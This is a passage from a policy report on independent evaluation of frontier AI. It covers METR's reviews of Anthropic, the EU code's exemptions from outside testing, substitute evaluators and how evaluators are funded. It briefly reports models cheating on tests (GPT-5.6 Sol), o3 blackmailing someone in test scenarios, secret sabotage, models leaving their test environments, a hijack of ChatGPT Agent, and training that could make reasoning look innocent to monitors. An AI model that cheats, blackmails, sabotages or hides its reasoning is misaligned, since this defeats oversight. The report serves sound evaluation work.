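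On this scale, the May 2026 review would probably count as AAL-1 at most, since METR took Anthropic's account of the survey largely on trust. The November review looks closer to AAL-2 because METR could compare the company's claims with internal data and interviews, though neither review was designed to catch a company that was lying.

### Reviews of compliance with safety frameworks

A company can also ask an outsider to check whether it follows its own safety framework, the document that states what it will test and which safeguards it will apply. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) describes a minimal, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each practical question, such as who does the review, what the reviewer may read and how much the public learns. A company with no experience of such reviews could start with the minimal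 options. Homewood and colleagues expect the reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but also to add costs, create some security risk and possibly damage the company's reputation.

Compliance is easiest to check when the framework is specific. A reviewer can quickly confirm whether a risk report appeared within six months, but judging whether the report's argument is strong enough is much harder. Thezvi reads Anthropic's current policy as relying mainly on such arguments. Anthropic can also change the policy at any time, so it could weaken the policy and still comply with it fully. A useful compliance review would therefore list the policy changes made since the previous review.

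Someone also has to ask for the review. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request an outside review of the risk report. It had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of its misalignment argument, but Claude is not independent of the company that developed it.

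### What a report should contain

Reviewers can judge only what a developer writes down, and some developers describe their tests in much more detail than others. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard called STREAM, initially for chemical and biological tests. Under it, developers would explain what a test measures and why that matters for the threat, how they got the best performance from the model, how they interpreted the results, and how people did on the same questions.

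The comparison with people is often the most important thing to report. A model's score of 60% on a set of virology questions is alarming if specialists average 40%, but much less so if they average 90%. Readers can't tell which is true from the model's score alone. Most of the problems METR found in staff surveys would have been exposed by a similar standard that required the exact questions, all the answer choices, how long each person had used the model, and how many people changed their answer after the company contacted them.

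### Evidence that the reviewer never sees

A reviewer can't assess a test that the developer never ran, and may not notice that a record is missing. The developer can leave records out by accident. For example, Anthropic searched in July for break-ins at real organisations and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

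An outsider who reviewed only the July findings could have checked every step of the reasoning and still counted three incidents. The missing transcripts were found because METR was going to receive the underlying records, which suggests that preparing evidence for an outsider can help even before the outsider reads it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are too few to test a search well. A search that misses 20% of incidents would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A reviewer could run a better test by hiding several dozen realistic incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

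Some numbers are also hard to check even when the developer shares them. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR its estimates of how much "effective compute" had grown between models. This measure combines computing power with improvements in training methods. METR received an explanation of the calculation but could not directly verify the result.

### Spot checks and raw transcripts

Reviewers can repeat a random sample of the developer's tests. Suppose a risk report relies on 40 tests, and 4 of them would not produce the same results if repeated. A reviewer who reruns 10 has about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four, and one who reruns 20 has about a 95% chance. The reviewer has to choose the sample after the developer has committed to its results, or the developer could take special care over the tests it knows someone will repeat. Reruns require only a few days of access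 to the model, and the developer's staff could run them while the reviewer watches.

Raw transcripts show whether a score measures what the developer says it does, as they did when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. The reviewer should choose which transcripts to read from a complete numbered list, and can check that list against the computing records. If the records show 50,000 runs but the developer lists only 46,000 transcripts, the developer should explain the other 4,000.

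Neither method identifies tests that the developer never ran. To find those gaps, the reviewer can list the main ways the model could cause harm, then open the risk report and look for evidence on each. METR did something close to this in its pilot review when it asked how Anthropic had decided which harmful actions would be too complex for Opus 4. Anthropic had not explained its judgement for two of the nine routes to harm in the report.

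### Staff interviews and signed statements

At the start of the pilot review, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions its assessment would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on relevant tests. Another was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

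Financial auditors similarly require managers to sign a letter confirming that they have provided all the relevant information, but auditing standards don't allow them to treat the letter as sufficient evidence by itself. Anthropic's answers to the checklist show why this caution is needed. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought, meaning training that rewards or penalises what the model writes in its reasoning. Such training could teach a model to write innocent-looking reasoning, which would weaken any argument based on reading it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

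A signed statement gives the company a reason to investigate before it answers, and it records who was responsible if the answer turns out to be wrong. A signature would not have prevented Anthropic's mistake, which was apparently an honest one. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

To check the answers further, METR asked to interview staff who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. This arrangement is better than OpenAI's approved list for Apollo, but METR had done only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the company's answers. If one in ten relevant employees knew of a problem, an interview with one randomly chosen employee would miss it 90% of the time, and interviews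 with 20 would miss it 12% of the time.

### Should the evidence itself be public?

Readers of a review usually can't see the evidence, so they must trust the reviewer's judgement. This problem was unusually severe in November. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the company's acceleration, including the majority of the evidence METR found most convincing. The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and METR's own staff disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

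Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR is worried about.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that confidential audits are premature. An accountant can check a company's books in private because the profession has agreed on how to do it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. It is also hard to tell whether good results on alignment tests mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra concludes that the field can't develop sound standards while it relies on judgements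 that nobody else can inspect.

Her argument is strongest for evidence about methods and safety tests, such as survey wording or how a company checks its monitors. Publishing such evidence would rarely help a rival build a stronger model, and other researchers could find faults the reviewer missed. McCandlish's argument is stronger for evidence about specific techniques that speed up research. Anthropic could show that evidence, unredacted, to a second organisation that had no part in METR's study, and publish both estimates. If the estimates differed widely, readers would know how much the 80% figure depended on METR's judgement.

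## What can be done where no qualified independent evaluator exists yet?

Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows a developer that cannot find a qualified outside evaluator to release its model under certain conditions. The chapter is the part of the EU code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

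### The two exemptions in the EU code

Signatories must normally have independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. Every signatory has to consider four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The duty to use external evaluators applies to each risk separately, so a signatory could have an evaluator for cyberattacks and claim an exemption for harmful manipulation.

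An independent evaluator does not depend on the developer for finances, operations or management, and the developer does not control its conclusions. A qualified evaluator has expertise in the risk, experience running model evaluations and good information security, and agrees to protect any confidential information it needs.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model can be any model that went on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, even if nobody ever assessed it under the code. It can also be a newer model that has passed the developer's full risk assessment, provided the EU's AI Office has received the report. In both cases the developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of developers'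 practices by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes the exempt model as "already proven comparably safe", which is stricter than the actual rule.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may ignore negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
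- No known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

Small gains could add up. Suppose that at each release a developer ignores a one-point rise on a benchmark, completes its own assessment, and uses the new model as the reference for the next. After ten releases, the score could be ten points higher without any outside test. The ban on material increases in risk should prevent this, but the developer is the first to judge what is material.

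The other exemption applies when a developer fails to appoint a qualified evaluator even though it searched early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as one example of such a search. A developer that uses this exemption must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

That decision has to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for weaknesses in the developer's tests, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been, but the code does not specify its size. If the risk is unacceptable with the margin included, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead.

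### A hypothetical search

For example, a European developer might need an outside evaluator to test for harmful manipulation in a new model that holds long spoken conversations. It opens a public call 12 weeks before release. The call takes four weeks, choosing an evaluator and signing a contract takes two, and testing takes four (the 20 business days that the code describes as appropriate for most evaluations). This leaves two weeks to act on the results. If the developer had opened the call six weeks before release, there would have been no time left for testing, however well qualified the evaluator.

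Three groups reply. A university psychology laboratory understands persuasion but has never evaluated a model. A computer security company has run many evaluations but knows nothing about persuasion. A qualified nonprofit cannot start for four months. The code is unclear about whether the developer must wait for the nonprofit, so the developer would probably claim the exemption.

The developer considers the risk unacceptable if a conversation with the model raises people's belief in a false claim by 10 percentage points or more. Its internal test finds a rise of 7 points, which would normally be acceptable. But outside tests of its earlier models found effects up to 1.5 times as large as its own tests did. Multiplying 7 by 1.5 gives 10.5, which is over the limit. The developer should therefore add safeguards, such as a filter for persuasive falsehoods, and test again. This calculation is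 a reasonable way to turn "added uncertainty" into a number, though the code does not prescribe it.

### Could the exemption reward a weak search?

A developer could benefit from failing to find an evaluator, because it would save time and avoid embarrassing findings. It can make failure more likely by offering low pay, restrictive publication terms or an inconvenient start date, because the code sets no minimum terms for a call for evaluators. The developer also judges the applicants itself. If it then adds only a tiny safety margin, it loses almost nothing from the failed search.

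The AI Office is the main check on developers that use no outside evaluator. They must justify the exemption in their report to the Office, which normally receives the report without redactions. But the Office can let a developer acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risk acceptable, but it need not justify the lack of an outside evaluator. The public summary need not include that justification either, so an evaluator the developer unfairly rejected might never learn what the developer told the Office.

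The AI Office could discourage weak searches for evaluators by asking for the text of the call, every reply and the reason for each rejection. It could also set a default safety margin large enough that finding an evaluator is usually the less burdensome choice. Clearer EU guidance on evaluators' qualifications would make the rejections easier to check.

A large American developer would now struggle to claim that nobody is available to test for loss of control. OpenAI has agreements with four organisations. Besides METR, Anthropic has approached Accenture, Faculty, SecureBio and Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But those organisations have few staff, and an evaluator working at Anthropic may have no time for a smaller company.

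Shortages of evaluators are therefore likely. The chapter's lead drafters assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 developers. With four risks each, those developers would need 20 to 60 evaluations for every generation of models, but the whole field has only a few dozen organisations, many of which specialise in one or two risks. The drafters also warn that the EU's computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years unless the Commission updates it.

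### An internal team that reports to the board

The most readily available substitute is a team of the developer's own employees who did not build the model. The European Commission's chapter describes a suitable structure, in which a board committee oversees risk, an executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it, and a separate person, such as the head of internal audit, tells the board whether the company's procedures are adequate.

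An internal team could replace some of what an outsider does only if the board appointed its head, set its budget and received its reports unedited. The team would also need computing power and the right to choose its own tests. Its main advantage is that it can read training data and internal transcripts without a new contract or any added risk of theft.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows the limits of internal review. Anthropic's staff had reviewed the report, yet METR found errors in the published version. This doesn't show what difference it would make if internal reviewers reported directly to the board, because the reviewers may have missed the errors, or their colleagues may not have acted on their comments.

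The main obstacle is that the team's members depend on the company for their salaries and careers. A board can protect them from the managers whose work they criticise, but it also has an interest in the company's success. The dismissals of safety researchers at OpenAI may have added to the pressure on the team.

### Testing by a rival company

A rival developer can test the model, since it has skilled evaluators, its own computing power and a motive to find faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in June and July 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both used ordinary API access, and each relaxed some of the filters around its models for the other's tests.

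Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describe Anthropic's main method. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 played the user and invented situations from 250 starting instructions, such as one in which a financial firm wants to sell risky products to a retired widow. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging, and researchers read some of them. OpenAI (2025) tested for jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming and obedience to a developer's instructions. The table gives some of the findings.

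| Tester | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests, usually after a simple direct request | The test used instructions that encouraged this and left out some of the product's filters |
| Anthropic | o3 behaved as well as Claude models or better on most tests, but blackmailed someone in 9% of runs of one scenario | Anthropic had to modify the scenario for o3, so the figure is not comparable with other models' |
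| OpenAI | Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in tests for invented facts | The models could not look anything up |
| OpenAI | Claude models slightly outperformed o3 at following the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them | OpenAI had found the test prompts by attacking its own models |

Neither company found a severely misaligned model. OpenAI's account suggests the exercise mostly confirmed problems it was already working on, although Anthropic also tested behaviour OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whether a model would leak evidence of wrongdoing to the press.

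The companies' tools fitted their own models best. Anthropic's harness represented tool use as plain text, a format unfamiliar to OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts. The harness also discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. A separate test of secret sabotage used the tool format built into each company's API but also discarded the hidden reasoning. In that test, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, and Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how capable the models were under those conditions. A rival's test can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Someone who knew the model well could have fixed the harness, but that would have required more cooperation between competitors.

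Rivalry between AI companies is a harder obstacle. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed that the two companies held talks in 2026 about a binding agreement. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the proposal was for each company to give the other API access to its commercially available models and promise not to keep the other's data. Rai describes the talks as ongoing, but Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, reports that the companies dropped the deal after it reached the contract stage. A deal on these terms would not have covered unreleased models.

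Two companies that test each other can hurt each other, so each has a reason to be gentle. When two companies did this in 2025, they exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which was sensible but also gave both sides a chance to bargain. A ring, where company A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, would weaken this incentive because no company would test the one that tests it. Bowman and colleagues expect coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising.

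### A government institute as first evaluator

A government institute can test a new kind of product before any private evaluator has a contract or a method for it. OpenAI's 2025 account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI describes how CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent when OpenAI launched the product, which could operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the model could take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

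Outside testers found serious problems that OpenAI's own staff had missed in a new product. But OpenAI wrote the account, and it had little reason to publicise problems it had not fixed.

Institutes have also been early testers of models whose developers had no arrangement with them, as UK AISI and CAISI were with Kimi K3.

The main obstacles are consent and capacity. An institute can choose to test an open model, but it normally needs the developer's agreement to test a closed one before release. Because its capacity is limited, it also has to decide which companies to help first. A public evaluator can also make the same kinds of mistake as a private one, as UK AISI's trouble with models that left their test environment shows.

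An institute depends on a government rather than on the developer's money, and that government may want its own companies to succeed. This gives readers some reason to be cautious when CAISI reports that Chinese models are behind American ones. CAISI's results are more credible where UK AISI reached a similar estimate with different tests, as it did for GLM-5.2's hacking ability.

### Chinese models and foreign evaluators

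American and British institutes have done much of the published outside testing of Chinese models, mainly because the developers release their weights. These tests give the public some information, but foreign evaluators know less about how people use the models in China, and a Chinese company is unlikely to show the American institute CAISI its training data or records of its internal incidents.

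China also has domestic evaluators. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, launched a platform in 2025 that tests Chinese and Western models for dangerous capabilities. Such a platform can compare models' outputs, but it does not show whether Chinese developers give anyone deep access before release.

A shortage of evaluators is only part of the problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in France. Mistral came last although the EU has some of the strictest AI rules, and xAI failed although it could have hired any of several American evaluators. This suggests that having evaluators or rules nearby is not enough to make a company safe, though the index grades safety practices in general and does not prove that these companies refused outside tests.

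An institute in a third country might be acceptable to both Chinese and American developers. Singapore's institute is a plausible candidate because it has led joint tests with other governments and tested one of Google's closed models inside an enclave. No Chinese developer has publicly accepted such an arrangement.

### Subject experts paired with evaluation engineers

Sometimes the necessary expertise is split between organisations. In the hypothetical search for a manipulation evaluator, the psychology laboratory and the security company each lacked what the other had. The code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so the two could apply together under one contract that also covers security and confidentiality.

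A pair could divide the work as follows:

1. The subject experts describe how the harm could happen and which steps most people would find difficult.
2. The engineers turn those steps into tasks and a scoring system.
3. Other experts attempt the same tasks, which gives a human score for comparison.
4. The engineers run the model, and the experts grade the answers without knowing which came from people.

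Virologists helped write the 322 questions about practical laboratory problems in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025). Other virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. Engineers could not have written these questions alone, and without the experts' scores, o3's 44% might have looked like a failure.

The main obstacle is the experts' time. If each of 300 questions takes two hours to write and one to check, the full set takes 900 hours, about half a year of full-time work for one person. A developer with a release date in 12 weeks would need at least two experts working full-time just to write and check the questions. Good answers to written questions also do not prove that the model could guide someone through real laboratory work.

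If the developer selects the experts and pays both groups, the arrangement is little better than hiring consultants. A university, foundation or government institute could hold the money instead and guarantee the right to publish.

### A shared test suite run under observation

Where nobody can design a new test in time, a developer can run an existing one while an outsider watches. The observer does not need to be an expert in AI, because the suite's authors have already chosen the questions and the scoring. A university, an auditing company or a national standards body could do it:

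1. The suite's authors send the observer a sealed set of questions that the developer has never seen.
2. The observer records the model's version, its settings and the hash of its weights, then opens the questions.
3. The developer runs every question once, and the observer keeps a copy of all the answers.
4. The authors score the answers and publish the result.

The sealed questions matter because a developer can train a model on published ones, even by accident. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 95% of 500 public questions but only 80% of 200 equally difficult sealed ones. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 15 points is strong evidence that the model learned the public questions. Each sealed set works only once with a given developer, unless the developer cannot read the questions as the model answers them.

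Google DeepMind's double-blind trial with AVERI was close to this arrangement but used an enclave instead of a human observer. AVERI had to trust code that it could not fully inspect. An observer in the room would have the same problem and would also depend on the developer's staff to explain what was happening.

More test suites are becoming available. Anthropic has released its SHADE-Arena tests of secret sabotage and its materials on agents that turn against their users, and Bowman and colleagues consider open release easier to scale up than joint exercises. But a fixed suite has no follow-up tests for unexpected results. If a model does something odd, the observer can record it but has no authority or expertise to investigate.

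### Joint testing for languages and countries without an institute

A country can lack evaluators even when good tests exist, because the tests are in English and the engineers live elsewhere. In 2025 the international network of government evaluators addressed part of this problem in an exercise led by Singapore. Its members tested two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi, Malay and Telugu, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to defeat safeguards.

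Safeguards varied in strength across languages and kinds of harm. The models the institutes used to grade answers also disagreed with human reviewers, more in some languages than in others. A developer that relied on an English test and an automatic grader could have missed both problems. Literal translation was also not enough, because a request that is obviously criminal in one country may mean nothing in another.

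The local work in such a test is manageable. With about 600 prompts per language and two models, reviewers in each country have about 1,200 answers to read, which takes one person 60 hours at three minutes per answer. They do not need powerful computers if another member of the network runs the models.

Kenyan researchers also wrote tasks for the network's test of AI agents, so people in a lower-income country can contribute more than translation. The main obstacle is their dependence on the institutes that lead the tests, which in that case were Singapore's and the United Kingdom's. If those institutes have other priorities next year, the next model may not be tested in Kiswahili. The lead institute could reduce this dependence by leaving the code, the prompts and enough computing credits for a second test, which Kenyan staff would run themselves.

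Joint tests are also slow, because several governments have to agree on methods and wording. They suit open models and products already on sale better than a closed model that a company wants to release next month.

### Risks that nobody knows how to test

All these substitutes depend on someone knowing what a good test would look like. For some risks nobody does, and recruiting more people will not solve that quickly. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Results become less reliable as evaluators move from single models to systems with tools and then to groups of agents, because each step adds more causes of variation.

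Anthropic had this problem in the 2025 exchange when it tested for deception and self-preservation. Its automated auditor often failed to set up the complicated situations correctly, and the grader did not correctly follow the consequences of the models' actions. Bowman and colleagues therefore published no scores for these behaviours. They treat their blackmail scenarios only as proof that models can behave this way, not as a measure of how often they do.

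In a new area, a developer can start with open-ended testing, which the code requires in any case, and ask several small groups to look for problems separately. Bowman and colleagues point out that no single team can explore every possible scenario. A behaviour that three groups find using different methods is probably real. The developer learns little if none of them finds anything, because all three may have looked in the wrong place.

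The code's list of suitable qualifications normally includes three years' experience in a directly relevant field, but in a young field, equivalent experience from study or from work with directly transferable knowledge also counts. For example, someone who has spent years uncovering fraud rings could help design a test for AI agents that collude. A developer can also set its own standard of acceptable risk where capability levels do not suit the risk, except for the four risks that every signatory must consider.

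Developers should respond differently to a missing evaluator than to a missing test. If a test exists but the evaluator is busy, the developer can delay the release or run the test under observation. If there is no accepted test, waiting a few months may change nothing. The developer then has to rely more on measures that don't require a precise estimate of the risk, such as releasing to a small group first, limiting the model's tools and monitoring its use closely.

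### Which substitutes keep the most independence?

The ranking below considers who chooses the tests, who pays and who can stop publication. It assumes that each arrangement is reasonably well run.

| Rank | Substitute | What protects its independence | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joint testing by several institutes | Public money; members can check one another | Agreement among governments may soften the findings |
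| 2 | One government institute | Public money; its own staff and methods | National interests; needs consent to test closed models early |
| 3 | Subject experts with engineers | Outside employers and professional reputations | The developer may select them, pay them or control publication |
| 4 | Rival company | Its own money, staff and tests | Commercial interest; fear of retaliation |
| 5 | Shared suite under observation | Outsiders write and score the test | The developer runs it; nobody can investigate further |
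| 6 | Internal team reporting to the board | Separation from the product's managers | The developer employs everyone involved |

Joint testing ranks above testing by one institute because no single government controls the result. This advantage is small when one or two members do nearly all the work, as in the test of AI agents.

The third-place ranking depends most on the contract. A pair of groups with outside funding and a right to publish could be as independent as a government institute. If the developer pays them and can block the report, they should rank below the rival company, which does not need the developer's money.

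A rival is more biased than an observer, but it can choose its own tests and pursue anything suspicious, while an observer can report only on the test it watched. Readers also know which results would benefit the rival commercially, and the tested company can answer publicly.

An internal team comes last even though it has the best access and may find more than any of the others. If it finds something serious and the board decides to say nothing, the public has no way of knowing.

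## How can a lasting supply of independent evaluators be built?

To still be working in five years, an evaluator needs money, skilled staff, good security, legal protection and developers that will let it return for more testing. The best-known groups now raise money more easily. In August METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Vals AI, which builds tests for particular industries, raised $40 million the same month.

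### Staff, security and legal protection

Skilled people are scarcer than money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said before the August announcement that the organisation was struggling to hire despite having raised substantial funding. METR then had about 35 employees and advertised salaries of up to $503,000. At that top salary, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year, but in October METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

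Evaluators compete for staff with AI companies, which can also offer shares. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes recruiting from leading PhD programmes and moving contractors into full-time jobs. Shared tools also help, because a new group doesn't have to write everything itself. METR has released Hawk, its software for running very large numbers of tests, and the intended users include at least one government unit.

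Small groups have the most trouble affording security. If a security lead costs $300,000 a year, that is 10% of a $3 million budget but less than 1% of a $40 million one. METR increased its security spending after the theft and the attempted break-in of 2026. It also scanned its own evaluations for signs that a model had hacked an outside organisation, and had found none by the end of August. A group with five employees might have had nobody to do that work.

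Evaluators also risk lawsuits from developers over unfavourable reports and from people harmed by models the evaluators had found safe. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection only for auditors who follow established good practice. Complete immunity would weaken evaluators' incentive to be careful.

Repeat access is the hardest of these needs to secure, because today the developer decides whether to invite an evaluator back. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" A multi-year contract would help if the developer could end it only for stated reasons, such as a breach of confidentiality. The evaluator could then publish a critical report in the first year and still test the next model.

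### Who pays, and what they can influence

Each way of paying an evaluator gives somebody the power to stop the money.

| Source of money | Who can stop it | Report the evaluator may hesitate to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | A few large donors | One that harms a company or cause a donor supports |
| Fees from the developer | The company under test | Any unfavourable report on that company |
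| Free computing credits | The company under test | Any unfavourable report on that company |
| Public money | Ministers or legislators | One that embarrasses the government or a national champion |
| Levy or pooled fund | The industry as a whole, by lobbying | One that leads the whole industry to oppose the fund |

METR accepts no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics still question its independence. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, points to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes other critics' objections to some evaluators' closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research.

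The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve organisations that do or support outside evaluation of AI. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of them grew with funding from effective altruists and share directors, advisers and former AI company staff. For instance, one METR board member used to be METR's chief operating officer and a founding adviser at Transluce.

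These ties do not show that a donor has changed a finding. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's staff survey in May, and in November it disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed a warning threshold. Donors probably influence which risks evaluators study more than what they find. A field funded mainly by people worried about catastrophe may produce many tests for loss of control and few for discrimination or bad medical advice. Public money and a wider range of donors would help with that.

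Free computing credits can be worth a great deal, even though no cash changes hands. The thieves who stole METR's key used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks without standing out from METR's own heavy use. If METR normally uses credits at close to that rate, it uses about $10 million worth a year, not far below all its contributions in 2024. An evaluator that depended on such gifts would have to stop testing if the company withdrew them. It could avoid this by budgeting for the market price, even while it accepts the credits.

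Public funding makes an evaluator dependent on a government instead of the developer. A new government can close an institute or change its priorities. A budget fixed for several years, with a duty to publish results, would give the institute some protection.

### How a levy would work

With a levy, every large developer pays into a fund under rules it cannot change, and somebody else chooses the evaluators. For example, if three developers have yearly revenues of $60 billion, $30 billion and $10 billion, a levy of 0.1% raises $60 million, $30 million and $10 million, for a total of $100 million. A board with no members from the companies assigns the evaluators and pays them from the fund. If the largest developer dislikes a report, it still owes the levy next year and still cannot choose who writes the next report.

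The companies could set up a similar pool voluntarily. But in this example the fund would lose 60% of its income if the largest developer left, so the board would have a strong reason to keep that company happy. Developers could not opt out of a levy required by law.

Drug regulation shows that compulsory payments can still cause concern. According to a reader's response to *Pathways to independence*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, industry fees provide about 90% of the European Medicines Agency's budget and 65% of the funding for the US Food and Drug Administration's work on human drugs. The response calls this an obvious conflict of interest. The US agency negotiates with the industry every five years over the fees and targets for how quickly it reviews new drugs. Companies can press together for faster reviews, even though no single company can punish the regulator for rejecting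 its product.

An AI levy should therefore come without any promise about how quickly evaluations will be finished. For instance, the legislature could set the rate for ten years, and the board could decide how long each evaluation takes. This would be clearly better than charging the company being tested a fee.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic agrees that developers should not pay their evaluators directly in the long run, but on 18 September it announced that it would pay its first embedded evaluator directly. Under the partnership described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

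Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). In March 2026, Accenture launched a security product that runs on Claude. Accenture also projected that its work with key AI partners, including Anthropic and OpenAI, would more than double in a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*.

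Anthropic's own criteria, published in October, are narrower than its critics'. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to have expertise and independence, and defines independence as holding no equity in the company under test and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet the second condition. If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. That $200 million would be almost 15 times METR's contributions in 2024.

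A large consultancy can afford to lose the evaluation fee more easily than a nonprofit can. But a report that found serious faults in Claude could hurt Accenture's sales of products and services based on Claude, and the people who run that business might object before it was published.

The collapse of the energy company Enron is a well-known warning from accounting. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron's accounts turned out to be false, and the company collapsed in 2001. In 2002 the US Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but it still let those companies pay for the audit.

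### The case for letting developers pay

Anthropic is paying Accenture mainly because the work is urgent and no settled system exists to fund it. Waiting for a levy could take years, and the models will keep improving in the meantime. Anthropic is also working with METR, which uses its own money, so the company does not rely only on an evaluator it pays. The agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Anthropic will use other evaluators, and Accenture will offer similar work to other developers.

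It also seems fairer for AI companies to pay for these checks than for charities to do so, because the companies create the risk and earn the revenue. Payment also lets the supply of evaluators grow with demand, because a consultancy that expects years of fees can hire and train people now, whereas a nonprofit has to raise the money first.

These are good reasons for developers to provide the money, but not for a developer to choose an evaluator with which it has a large sales partnership. Anthropic and Accenture could reduce the problem by publishing how much business they do together, fixing the evaluation fee for several years, and giving Faculty's evaluators the right to publish without approval from Accenture's sales staff. They could also have a second organisation repeat some of Faculty's tests, so that readers could see whether Faculty's results were consistently milder.

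### What the evaluators' letter asks for

The open letter on embedded evaluation appeared on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. Under AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an evaluation organisation should meet at least three conditions on money and control:

- No frontier AI company owns or governs it.
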